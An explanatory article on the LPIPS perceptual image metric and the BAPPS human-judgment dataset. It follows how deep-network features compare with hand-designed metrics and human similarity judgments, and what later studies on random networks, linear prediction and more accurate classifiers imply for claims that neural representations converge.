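# Deep features as a perceptual metric (LPIPS) as early evidence of representational convergence

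## How images are compared, and what it means for networks to converge

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how different two images look to a person. It does this by comparing the internal responses that the two images produce in a neural network trained for some other purpose. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced the measure in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), after finding that networks of different designs, trained on different tasks, match human judgments of similarity better than the standard formulas do.

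*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) later cited that finding to support a much larger idea, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Phillip Isola is an author of both papers. Whether the 2018 finding supports the larger idea depends on what "converging" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

### Comparing two images by formula

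A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness or colour of each pixel. The simplest way to compare two images of the same size is to subtract one from the other pixel by pixel, square the differences and average them:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixel values in two images. The L2 pixel distance is the square root of the sum of those squared differences, so for images of a given size the two measures always rank pairs in the same order.

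The formula compares each pixel without regard to its neighbours, so its results can differ from human judgement. *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Li, 2016) gives the example of two identical images offset by one pixel, which look the same to a person but have a large pixel distance. Blurring an image produces only a small pixel distance, because neighbouring pixels mostly have similar values and averaging them changes each number only a little, yet the picture loses its edges and fine texture and looks plainly worse.

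Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, adjusting each alteration until the mean squared error was about 210. By that measure, all five copies were equally far from the original, although some looked nearly perfect and others badly damaged.

Their alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small regions of the two images on average brightness, contrast, and the pattern that remains after factoring out both. It combines the three into a score that reaches 1 only for identical images. Among the copies of the boat photograph, SSIM gave 0.990 to the one with shifted brightness and 0.917 to the one with stretched contrast, but only 0.775 to the noisy copy, 0.705 to the blurred copy and 0.695 to the heavily compressed copy.

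Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2011), a different team from the one behind LPIPS, introduced a later formula, FSIM, in *FSIM*. It compares how steeply brightness changes at each point and how closely the image's component waves line up there, as they do at edges. It gives more weight to points where the waves line up strongly.

L2, SSIM and FSIM are hand-designed, low-level metrics that work from pixels and simple local patterns. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why such formulas are unlikely to capture human judgment fully. First, people respond to complex structure in an image. Second, their judgments change with context. A red circle may seem closer to a red square or to a blue circle, depending on what the viewer has in mind. Third, human similarity judgments may not follow the mathematical rules that define a distance.

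### Deep features and perceptual losses

A neural network for images processes its input in a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this period, each layer slides a set of small filters over the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. These responses are the layer's activations, also called deep features. The filters are learned during training rather than chosen by hand. The network is typically trained to name the object in each picture from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

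By 2016 several groups were measuring the distance between images in deep features instead of pixels. Johnson and colleagues used VGG-16, a 16-layer network already trained on ImageNet. Writing $\phi_j(x)$ for the activations of layer $j$ when the network receives image $x$, they defined the distance between an output image $\hat{y}$ and a target $y$ as

$$\ell_j(\hat{y},y)=\frac{1}{C_jH_jW_j}\,\lVert \phi_j(\hat{y})-\phi_j(y)\rVert_2^2$$

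where $C_j$ is the number of filters in the layer and $H_j$ and $W_j$ are the height and width of its grid. The arithmetic is that of mean squared error, with activations in place of pixels. They then trained a second network to enlarge small, coarse images, adjusting it to make this distance small while VGG-16 itself stayed fixed. A quantity that training pushes down is called a loss, and this kind became known as a perceptual loss.

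A single network provides several ways to measure the distance between images, because some layers are more sensitive to detail than others. When Johnson and colleagues searched for an image whose early-layer activations matched those of a target, the result was usually indistinguishable from the target by eye. Matching later layers preserved the content and overall layout but not the colour, texture or exact shape.

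Johnson and colleagues used such a loss to enlarge images by factors of four and eight, with better fine detail than a pixel loss gave. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) reports sharp, natural-looking images from a similar loss in three other applications, including image compression. Such losses were called "perceptual" largely because of results like these. But a loss that helps a network produce sharp pictures can still differ from a person on which of two damaged pictures is closer to the original, so good-looking output is only indirect evidence that the distance matches human judgment.

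More direct tests were scarce. In *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2015), Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues found that human observers reliably preferred images from networks trained on a version of SSIM, a hand-designed formula, to images from networks trained on pixel distance. A few researchers had also built image metrics from the activations of VGG and of AlexNet, an earlier and smaller network. But there was no broad comparison with human judgments across different networks and kinds of training, so Zhang and colleagues set out to make one.

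### How a representation fixes what is near

Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function that assigns a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, to every input. The distance between two images is the distance between their vectors, so the representation determines which images are close together and which are far apart.

This makes it possible to compare networks that have nothing obvious in common. If one network describes an image with 256 numbers and another with 4,096, one list can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other. But both networks can process the same three photographs, say of a cat, a dog and a lorry, and each will give three distances between them. If the cat is closer to the dog than to the lorry in both, the networks agree on that comparison. The full table of such relations over thousands of images is the representation's similarity structure. Huh and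 colleagues build theirs from inner products, which measure how closely two vectors point the same way, and call the resemblance between two such structures "alignment".

The same comparison can include people, even though we can't extract feature vectors from them. Researchers show a person an image and two altered copies, ask which copy looks closer to the original, and check whether the same copy is closer by the network's distances.

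### Three claims about convergence

Three claims often go under the same name:

- The distances inside a network match human judgments of similarity.
- The distances inside one network match the distances inside another.
- Two networks contain the same individual features, such as a unit in each that responds to curves of a certain orientation.

How well networks agree with people can differ from how well they agree with each other. Two networks may each match human judgments on most images but make their errors on different ones, so their agreement with each other could be quite modest. Conversely, two programs that both compute L2 agree perfectly with each other but rather poorly with people.

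Two networks can produce the same distances between images without having the same features. Rotating a network's feature space leaves every distance the same but makes each coordinate a mixture of several of the original ones. Two networks can also have the same features and still differ in which images they place close together. This could happen if one had many units for texture and few for shape, and the other had the opposite.

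### Evidence from 2014 and 2015

Evidence bearing on convergence was available several years before the 2018 LPIPS study.

Some of that evidence came from neuroscience. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared networks with the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects. They recorded activity at 168 sites in two macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then gave the same images to thousands of networks. For each site, they found the weighted sum of a network's outputs that best matched the site's responses to some of the images, then tested it on the rest.

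Networks that recognised objects better also predicted neural responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings and 0.78 among those the team had tuned for recognition, without using any neural data. The team's best network predicted 48.5% of the explainable variation in neural response, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. A hypothetical model with perfect knowledge of the category labels predicted the responses significantly less well, so the resemblance between brain and network did not come only from both sorting images by category.

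Yamins and colleagues also compared similarity structures, using a table of how differently the neurons responded to each pair of images. The network's table matched the neurons' table almost as closely as noise in the recordings allowed, but they computed it after fitting the network's outputs to the neurons. Such a fit can stretch some directions of the feature space and shrink others, so the result is weaker than a match between the brain's distances and the network's own. The recordings also came from monkeys, so they don't show how similar a person would judge two images to be.

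For agreement between networks, the early landmark is Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They cut networks in two and joined the first part of one to the last part of another. Between the parts they placed a "stitching layer", a linear map that they trained to make the hybrid classify ImageNet pictures correctly. The last part always came from AlexNet. The first part came from a network trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), or on a mixture of the two. AlexNet on its own got 43% of the pictures wrong with its first guess. The hybrids had these error rates:

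| Join at convolutional layer | First part trained on ImageNet | First part trained on Places | First part trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

When Lenc and Vedaldi left out the trained map and joined the parts directly, the error rose above 99%, so the networks did not store the same information in the same units. With the map in place, the early layers were nearly interchangeable. Huh and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that training on different image collections leads to similar representations. The results support this for the first two layers, but at the fifth layer the network trained on scenes was a much poorer substitute.

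Stitching is also a lenient test. It shows that a linear map can turn one network's features into features the other can use for classification. That map can change the distances between images, so two networks that stitch together well may still differ in which images they place close together.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) ran the most direct early test of shared features in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks, nearly identical in design to AlexNet, on the same images, varying only the random initial weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. For each unit in one network, they then looked in the same layer of another for the unit whose activity had the highest correlation with it across the ImageNet validation images.

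Some units had almost perfect counterparts, but many had none with a correlation above 0.5, which is a modest threshold. The share of unmatched units was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. These networks shared a design and a training set, which are about the most favourable conditions for finding matches.

Part of the mismatch seems to arise because networks divide the same features among their units differently. One network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces where another uses five, so their units cannot be paired one to one. In line with this, Li and colleagues could predict a second-layer unit in one network from an average of 2.5 units in the other almost as well as from all of them. For first-layer units, they used an average of 4.7 and lost more accuracy, with a prediction error of 0.235 compared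 with 0.170 using all the units. They concluded that small groups of units span the same subspaces in different networks, though the individual units differ. For the third layer and above, their predictions were poor even when they allowed any number of units, and they could not fully explain why.

### The universality hypothesis

The best-known statement of the claim about features, called the universality hypothesis, came after LPIPS. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) states it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single unit, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. The hypothesis therefore requires networks to have the same features, connected in the same way, which is a stronger condition than matching distances.

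Olah and colleagues presented the idea as deliberately speculative and called their evidence anecdotal. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four networks with different designs. They also found a less expected kind of unit in all four, which responds to fine detail on one side of its field of view and coarse patterns on the other. It probably helps locate the edges of objects against a blurred background.

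They were also wary of correlational evidence like that gathered by Li and colleagues, because different features, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector, would tend to respond to the same photographs. They thought a proper test would first establish what each feature responds to, then find that feature in many networks, and then check that the weights around it have the same structure. They thought the hypothesis was probably true, but both of their examples were low-level features, and they did not know whether such features were typical.

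## The 2018 study: human judgments against networks trained in different ways

To compare deep features with human judgments, Zhang and colleagues needed judgments covering many kinds of image damage. Existing collections were narrow. The largest, TID2013, had about 500,000 judgments but only 25 source images, altered in 24 ways, so the team built the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS), which has about 484,000 judgments on small patches cut from thousands of photographs.

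### The BAPPS dataset

Each item in BAPPS is a triplet, made up of a reference patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two altered versions of it. A person picks the version that looks closer to the reference. Psychologists call this format a two-alternative forced choice, or 2AFC. The altered patches come from three sources:

- **Traditional distortions.** These are 20 basic editing operations, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, JPEG compression and geometric warping, and 308 combinations of two operations in sequence.
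- **Network-made distortions.** The team briefly trained 96 networks on tasks such as removing noise and restoring colour. The aim was to collect the typical flaws of such networks, so their designs and training losses varied at random.
- **Real algorithms.** These patches are the output of existing programs for four tasks: enlarging images, creating in-between video frames, sharpening blurred video and colouring black-and-white pictures.

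The 151,400 training triplets contain only the first two kinds of distortion and have two judgments each. The 36,300 test triplets cover all three kinds and have five judgments each.

Small patches made it easier to cover a wide range of images. They also kept people's attention on low-level similarity, since a patch of this size rarely shows enough for its meaning to affect the choice. The results therefore concern how people see damage to texture, edges and colour, and provide little evidence about whether people and networks agree that a dog resembles a wolf.

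The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and took about three seconds per choice. The team mixed in check questions with obvious answers, and about 90% of workers got at least 14 of 15 right.

In the 2AFC test, people can choose which aspect of similarity to judge. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues also ran a test of "just noticeable differences", in which each question has a correct answer. Workers saw a reference patch for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, a second patch for one second. They then said whether the two were the same. A good metric should give small distances to the pairs that people confuse.

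Networks that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of .928 between their scores. The correlation is across networks, so it doesn't measure how often individual answers agreed.

### From activations to a distance

Zhang and colleagues turned each network into a metric with the same recipe:

1. Give both patches to the network and record the activations at several layers. At each position in a layer's grid, the activations form a list of numbers with one entry per filter, or channel.
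2. Divide each list by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one patch's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer.
5. Add up the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat{y}^l_{ij}$ and $\hat{y}^l_{0,ij}$ for the two normalised lists at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, and $w_l$ for the channel weights:

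$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{y}^l_{ij}-\hat{y}^l_{0,ij})\rVert_2^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel.

In a layer with two channels and weights of 1, the reference patch might give the vector (3, 4) at some position. This vector has length 5, so normalising it gives (0.6, 0.8). If an altered patch gives (4, 3), that normalises to (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, and their squares sum to 0.08. If another altered patch gives (6, 8), that also normalises to (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is 0.

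Without normalising, the order would be reversed, because the squared distance from (3, 4) is 2 to (4, 3) but 25 to (6, 8). The recipe compares the relative pattern of filter responses at each position and ignores their overall strength. The perceptual loss of Johnson and colleagues did not ignore overall strength.

The uncalibrated distance sets every weight to 1, so nothing in it comes from human similarity judgments. The evidence for convergence comes from this distance. Fitting the weights to human choices would make any network agree more with people, and would probably make different networks agree more with one another, whatever they had learned in training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) keeps the weights equal for this reason when it uses BAPPS to test whether perceptual similarity emerges in newer networks.

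### Scoring a metric against divided judges

People often disagree about which patch is closer, so the 2AFC score gives partial credit. If four of the five judges prefer one patch, a metric scores 0.80 for picking it and 0.20 for picking the other. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rule, in which a tie scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all triplets, and guessing gives 50%.

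The same rule gives an expected score for a person. If judges split four to one on a triplet, a person has an 80% chance of choosing the popular patch, which scores 0.8, and a 20% chance of choosing the other, which scores 0.2. The expected score is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A metric that always chooses the popular patch scores 0.8, so the human score is not an upper limit for metrics.

The score depends only on which distance is smaller, not on how much smaller. Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, used the sizes of both distances to estimate how likely people were to choose each patch. Metrics built on learned features still performed much better than L2 and SSIM.

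### The results

Zhang and colleagues tested three networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures: AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet, a very small network about as accurate as AlexNet. They also tested AlexNet-type networks that had learned without human labels:

- **K-means** is a method of setting each layer's filters by finding clusters in the data, with no further training task.
- **Moving objects** is the network of Pathak, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Features by Watching Objects Move*. It learned to outline objects in single video frames, using the objects' motion in the video to work out the right answers.
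- **Split-Brain** comes from Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Split-Brain Autoencoders*. One half of the network predicts an image's colours from its lightness, and the other half predicts lightness from colour.
- **Jigsaw** learned to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order.
- **BiGAN** learned its features alongside a network that generates images.

The table gives 2AFC scores in per cent for the uncalibrated distances. The last column is the unweighted mean of six test sets, one for each of the two kinds of distortion and the four real-algorithm tasks.

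| Metric | Traditional distortions | Network-made distortions | Real algorithms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| FSIM | 61.4 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 63.8 |
| AlexNet, random weights | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| K-means | 66.6 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 66.6 |
| Moving objects | 66.5 | 80.7 | 64.1 | 67.2 |
| Split-Brain | 69.5 | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.5 |
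| Jigsaw | 71.5 | 82.0 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| BiGAN | 69.8 | 83.0 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| VGG | 70.1 | 81.3 | 62.6 | 67.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 73.3 | 82.6 | 64.0 | 68.6 |
| AlexNet | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| Humans | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Every network that had learned from images beat every hand-designed formula overall. The four self-supervised networks scored between 67.2 and 68.4, in the same range as the three classifiers, so agreement with people's judgments did not depend on training with human labels. Zhang and colleagues called this an emergent property shared across networks.

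AlexNet scores 5.7 points above L2, and people score 10.7 points above it. AlexNet therefore closes about half of the gap between L2 and people, so saying that networks "match" human judgment overstates the result.

The human score may be too high, because the formula counts each judge as agreeing with their own vote. When five judges split four to one, the formula gives 0.68, but only six of the ten possible pairs of judges agree, which is 0.60. If Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to the five recorded votes, as their description implies, counting only pairs of different judges would lower the overall human score from 73.9 to about 67.4. AlexNet would then predict a judge's choice about as well as another judge does.

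But even that would not match human judgments. When the team trained VGG on human judgments of similar distortions, its score on the traditional distortions rose from 70.1 to 79.3, so people evidently had consistent preferences that the uncalibrated distance missed.

Five votes per triplet also leave a lot of noise in the data. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives this as one reason metrics score lower on BAPPS than on PieAPP, a dataset with up to 40 judgments per triplet.

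### Where the networks' advantage comes from

The results differ widely between kinds of distortion, which the overall averages don't show. On traditional distortions, trained AlexNet improves on L2 by 10.7 points and AlexNet with random weights by only 0.6, so nearly all of the advantage comes from training.

On network-made distortions, however, random weights score 80.7, the same as the moving-objects network and 2.9 points above L2. Trained AlexNet is 5.3 points above L2, so an untrained network gets more than half of that advantage. The structure of a convolutional network seems to account for much of the improvement on these distortions. But across all six test sets, random weights gain only 1.1 points over L2. Zhang and colleagues concluded that architecture alone does not explain the result, although later studies found stronger untrained networks.

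The trained networks' advantage over L2 is smaller on the output of real algorithms, and it isn't uniform. On colourised pictures, L2 scores 63.5, ahead of k-means (63.1), the jigsaw network (62.8) and VGG (60.2). AlexNet scores highest among the uncalibrated networks, at 65.0. On in-between video frames, L2 scores 55.0 and every trained network scores at least 59.8.

The networks' large lead over hand-designed formulas probably depends partly on the choice of distortions in BAPPS. These include shifts and warps, which inflate pixel distance and which SSIM was not designed to handle. When Zhang and colleagues tried the networks on the older TID2013 images, uncalibrated AlexNet scored close to FSIM, the best of the metrics they compared, instead of far ahead of it. They think the geometric distortions in BAPPS probably account for the difference.

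### What human judgments add

The name LPIPS refers to the versions that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the BAPPS training judgments. They tried three:

- **Linear calibration** leaves the network as it is and learns only the channel weights, 1,152 of them for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG.
- **Fine-tuning** starts from the trained classifier and adjusts the whole network.
- **Training from scratch** starts from random weights and uses only the human judgments.

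In each case a second, very small network takes the two distances in a triplet and predicts the share of judges who will choose each patch. Training reduces the error of that prediction. The channel weights can't go below zero, because a bigger difference in a feature should never make two patches count as more alike.

Linear calibration raised the overall score from 68.9 to 69.8 for AlexNet, from 68.6 to 70.0 for SqueezeNet and from 67.0 to 69.2 for VGG. AlexNet's uncalibrated distance already scored 5.7 points higher than L2 pixel distance, and calibration added 0.9 points, so most of its advantage was present before it was fitted to human similarity judgments.

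The fitted weights show some mismatch between AlexNet's features and human judgments. Calibration set the weights of about half of AlexNet's channels to zero, from 80% in the first layer down to 28% in the fifth. Some of these channels may duplicate others, but the equal weighting clearly included many that the calibrated metric did not need.

The fairest test of the fitted versions is on real algorithms, since their training included none of that output:

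| Network | Uncalibrated | Linear calibration | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 64.0 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| AlexNet | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| VGG | 62.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 64.0 |

Fine-tuning gave lower scores than linear calibration, by 1.0 point for AlexNet, 0.6 for SqueezeNet and 0.1 for VGG. AlexNet also fell below its uncalibrated score. But on the distortions used in training, fine-tuning had given all three networks better scores than linear calibration. Zhang and colleagues thought the networks had overfitted to the peculiarities of those distortions, which made them worse at measuring similarity in general.

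The AlexNet row also contains some of the best evidence for emergence. On the outputs of real algorithms, a network trained only to classify objects scored 65.0, almost the same as the 65.2 scored by one trained from scratch on about 300,000 human judgments.

Most people use a calibrated version of LPIPS. The team's PyPI page, *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, lists calibrated AlexNet as the default and equal weights as an option. A result reported simply as "LPIPS" is therefore usually not evidence about what a network learned by itself. LPIPS is also no longer the best available metric. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), it scores 69.5 on a 2AFC test that uses the output of image-editing and 3D programs, against 72.9 for DreamSim, a newer metric, and 77.9 for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose AI model.

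### How different were the networks?

The claim that the property is "shared across networks" depends on how much the networks differed. Zhang and colleagues varied architecture and training task, but never both at once. They trained three architectures to classify ImageNet pictures and used variants of AlexNet for all the other tasks. The study had no VGG trained to solve jigsaws, for example, so it can't show whether the effect of a task depends on the architecture.

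All the networks were also convolutional, a design that builds in some tolerance to shifts and a focus on local patterns. The results don't show whether a network without that structure would produce similar distances.

Most of the networks were trained on the same pictures. According to Zhang, Isola and Efros, the k-means, jigsaw, BiGAN and Split-Brain networks all learned from ImageNet, without its labels. The exception is the moving-objects network, which Pathak and colleagues trained on 1.6 million frames from about 205,000 online videos. Its overall score of 67.2 suggests that ImageNet is not essential, though that was the lowest score among the four self-supervised networks. With only one such network, it is hard to tell how much of the similarity in scores comes from the shared pictures.

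The scores also leave open whether the networks agree with each other.

### "A good feature is a good feature"

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether networks that are better at recognising objects are also better at predicting human judgments. They used results from two tasks on PASCAL, a standard set of photographs. Classification is naming the kinds of object in a picture, and detection is drawing a box around each one. Across AlexNet-type networks, the 2AFC score on the two kinds of distortion correlated with classification at .640 and with detection at .363. Classification and detection correlated with each other at .429, so the perceptual test was about as closely related to the two recognition tasks as they were to each other.

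The researchers concluded from this that "a good feature is a good feature". In their view, perceptual similarity is a consequence of representations that predict important structure in the world, rather than a separate faculty. They linked this to the finding that networks better at recognition also better predict brain activity in macaques. If the explanation is right, any system that learns to predict that structure should end up with similar distances between images, which is close to the later Platonic representation hypothesis.

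The correlations are weak evidence for such a broad idea. The team's plot shows 13 AlexNet-type networks. If the calculation used all 13, the correlation of .363 is not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval around .640 runs from about .14 to .88.

Individual networks also depart from the pattern. In the comparison by Zhang, Isola and Efros, the moving-objects network had the best detection score of any network trained without labels, 52.2, while k-means scored 45.6. But on the BAPPS distortions, the moving-objects network scored 73.6, lower than k-means at 74.8.

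The correlations leave out VGG and SqueezeNet. Of the three classifiers, VGG was the largest and the most accurate on ImageNet, but it had the lowest 2AFC score. This was an early sign of the reversal that later studies found among more accurate networks.

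## Later tests with untrained networks, more accurate networks and controlled objectives

Later experiments cast doubt on two predictions that follow from Zhang and colleagues' argument that agreement with people comes from learning. The first is that an untrained network should match human judgements poorly, and the second is that a network that recognises objects better should match them more closely.

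### Random networks that vote

The only untrained network in the 2018 study, an AlexNet with random weights, scored 64.3 overall, barely above L2. In 2021, Amir and Weiss, in *Understanding and Simplifying Perceptual Distances*, got much better results from random VGG networks with two changes. They had 20 random networks vote on each triplet, which reduces the effect of any one network's random filters. They also shifted the weights in each first-layer filter to average zero for each colour, so that the filter responds only to variation in each colour within a patch.

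With these changes, random VGG came close to trained VGG on the two kinds of distortion in BAPPS, traditional and network-made. A much simpler random network did slightly better. It takes patches of 3 × 3 pixels, processes each one separately through six more layers, and averages the results over windows of 32 × 32 pixels.

Comparing the random networks with VGG made it easier for them to do well. In 2018, VGG had the lowest score of the three classifiers on both traditional and network-made distortions. On the network-made distortions, even the single random AlexNet had scored almost as well as VGG. The test also left out the output of real algorithms. So a network can roughly match VGG's score on these distortions without learning anything, but SqueezeNet's higher score on traditional distortions suggests that learning may still help.

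### What a random network measures

Amir and Weiss also worked out what the simple network computes. Each patch $p$ passes through the layers on its own and comes out as a feature vector $\phi(p)$. The last step averages these vectors over a window. If the window contains patches $s_1,\dots,s_N$ in one image and $t_1,\dots,t_N$ in the other, the squared distance between the two averages is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[K(s_i,s_j)-2K(s_i,t_j)+K(t_i,t_j)\big]$$

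where $K(p,q)=\phi(p)\cdot\phi(q)$ measures how alike two patches are to the network. In an infinitely wide network, the chance differences between random filters average out, and $K$ becomes a fixed function that falls as the pixel distance between the patches grows. The formula is then a standard statistical measure of how much two distributions differ, called the maximum mean discrepancy. Amir and Weiss proved that the network's distance equals this discrepancy between the patches in the two images, averaged over all windows.

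The network compares which small patches each window contains and ignores where in the window they lie. Suppose a window holds only two patches, and that $K$ is 1 for identical patches and 0 for the two different patches A and B. A window with A on the left and B on the right is at distance 0 from a window with the two swapped, even if every pixel differs. The squared distance from either window to one with two copies of A is (2 − 4 + 4)/4 = 0.5.

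This helps explain why such a network avoids two failures of pixel distance. Moving an image by one pixel leaves nearly the same patches in each window, so the network's distance stays small. Blurring replaces the patches that contain sharp edges, so the network's distance grows. Amir and Weiss built a metric that compares patch distributions directly, without a deep network. Its score on the two kinds of distortion was within the confidence interval for trained VGG.

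The theorem also implies that any two infinitely wide random networks of this design give exactly the same distances, though neither has learned anything. A shared design can therefore make networks agree with each other, and to some extent with people. All the networks in the 2018 study were convolutional, so some of their common success could come from that design.

Random and trained networks agree less as the images being compared become less alike. Amir and Weiss searched for the single image with the smallest total distance to a set of target images. When the targets were slightly different crops of one photograph, both trained and random networks produced sharp images. When the targets were more varied faces, trained VGG still produced sharp images, but the patch metric produced very unrealistic ones. Most of the difference between trained and random VGG on dissimilar images disappeared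 when the random network was given trained filters in its first layer alone.

### Predicting pixels without a network

Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, used neither a network nor training images. Their metric, LASI, goes through an image pixel by pixel. At each pixel, it finds the 12 weights that best predict each value in the part of the image already covered from 12 neighbouring values, with errors near the current pixel counting most. These weights describe the local structure, such as whether brightness tends to continue along a row. The distance between two images is the average distance between their weights at corresponding pixels.

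LASI averaged 68.4 across the six BAPPS test sets, above uncalibrated VGG (67.0) and 0.5 points below uncalibrated AlexNet. On traditional distortions it scored 73.8, higher than any of the uncalibrated networks in the 2018 study. On real algorithms it averaged 63.8, compared with AlexNet's 65.0. These results are a stronger challenge than those from the random networks because they cover all of BAPPS and leave AlexNet with only a small lead.

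Two metrics with similar scores can still assign different distances to the same images. Severo and colleagues started from noisy copies of images and changed them step by step, holding the distance from the original fixed under one metric while raising or lowering it under the other. For both LASI and LPIPS, they found pairs of images at the same measured distance from the original, although one looked plainly closer to it. The two metrics also failed in different ways. Severo and colleagues suggest that the metrics may succeed for different reasons, and they question whether BAPPS is a valid test beyond small patches.

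### Distances and the probability of images

Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation Between Statistical Learning and Perceptual Distances*, offer a reason why systems with different purposes might arrive at similar distances. They start from the efficient coding hypothesis in neuroscience, which holds that the senses evolved to represent efficiently the signals they usually receive. A system with limited capacity should make finer distinctions among common images than among rare ones. A small change of a given size in pixels should therefore look bigger when the original image is of a more probable kind:

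$$\frac{D_p(x_1,x_2)}{\mathrm{RMSE}(x_1,x_2)}\approx p(x_1)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma>0$$

Here $D_p$ is the perceived distance, RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error, and $p(x_1)$ is the probability of the original among natural images. Hepburn and colleagues estimated this probability with a separate network and found that it was related to the sensitivity of two perceptual metrics, one of them a multi-scale version of SSIM, but not to the sensitivity of pixel distance.

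They then looked at autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. All had been trained on natural images without human judgments, and some used pixel error as their only measure of how good the rebuilt image was. Distances between the codes had a rank correlation of up to 0.77 with human ratings of the distorted images in TID2013, compared with 0.63 for SSIM.

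Hepburn and colleagues also trained autoencoders on random noise and tested them on photographs. When training minimised pixel error, the rebuilt photographs scored 13.2 decibels on a standard measure of fidelity, where higher is better. When training instead minimised a perceptual metric, the scores were 18.9 decibels for one metric and 21.2 for the other. The metrics evidently supplied information about what photographs are like that the noise could not.

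If this account is right, any system that adapts to the statistics of natural images should develop somewhat similar distances between images, whatever its task, which would provide a mechanism for convergence. But the evidence is mostly correlational, and TID2013 has only 25 source images. The account also doesn't easily explain the results from random networks, which haven't adapted to any images. Perhaps the convolutional design already captures some of the relevant statistics, since it processes nearby pixels together and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears.

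### More accurate classifiers

Zhang and colleagues found that networks better at recognising objects tended, loosely, to agree more with people about similarity, but they found this only among AlexNet-type networks, which are weak by later standards. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) tested the relation on 722 networks, using uncalibrated distances. The networks were trained on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the size of the BAPPS patches.

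Their networks came from three families. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry information past some layers, and the number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. EfficientNets are a later convolutional family. Vision transformers cut the image into squares and exchange information between all the squares, so they have much less built-in bias toward local patterns.

Agreement with people rose with ImageNet accuracy at first, peaked early and then fell. ResNet-6, a tiny network, scored 69.1 on BAPPS, just above AlexNet's 68.9. ResNet-18 scored 68.5 with 52.0% accuracy, and EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2 with 66.3% accuracy. Past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and BAPPS score was −0.84. ResNet-3 and ResNet-200 had similar scores although their accuracy differed by 45 percentage points.

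The same pattern appeared within the training of a single network. ResNet-50 and ResNet-200 reached their best scores within the first few passes through the training images, when they still got most pictures wrong, and their scores fell as training continued. Kumar and colleagues could raise the score of every design by weakening the network in some way, such as stopping training early or using fewer or narrower layers:

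| Network | Standard training | Best weakened version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | 69.5 |
| Vision transformer, base size | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| Vision transformer, large size | 67.9 | 68.4 |

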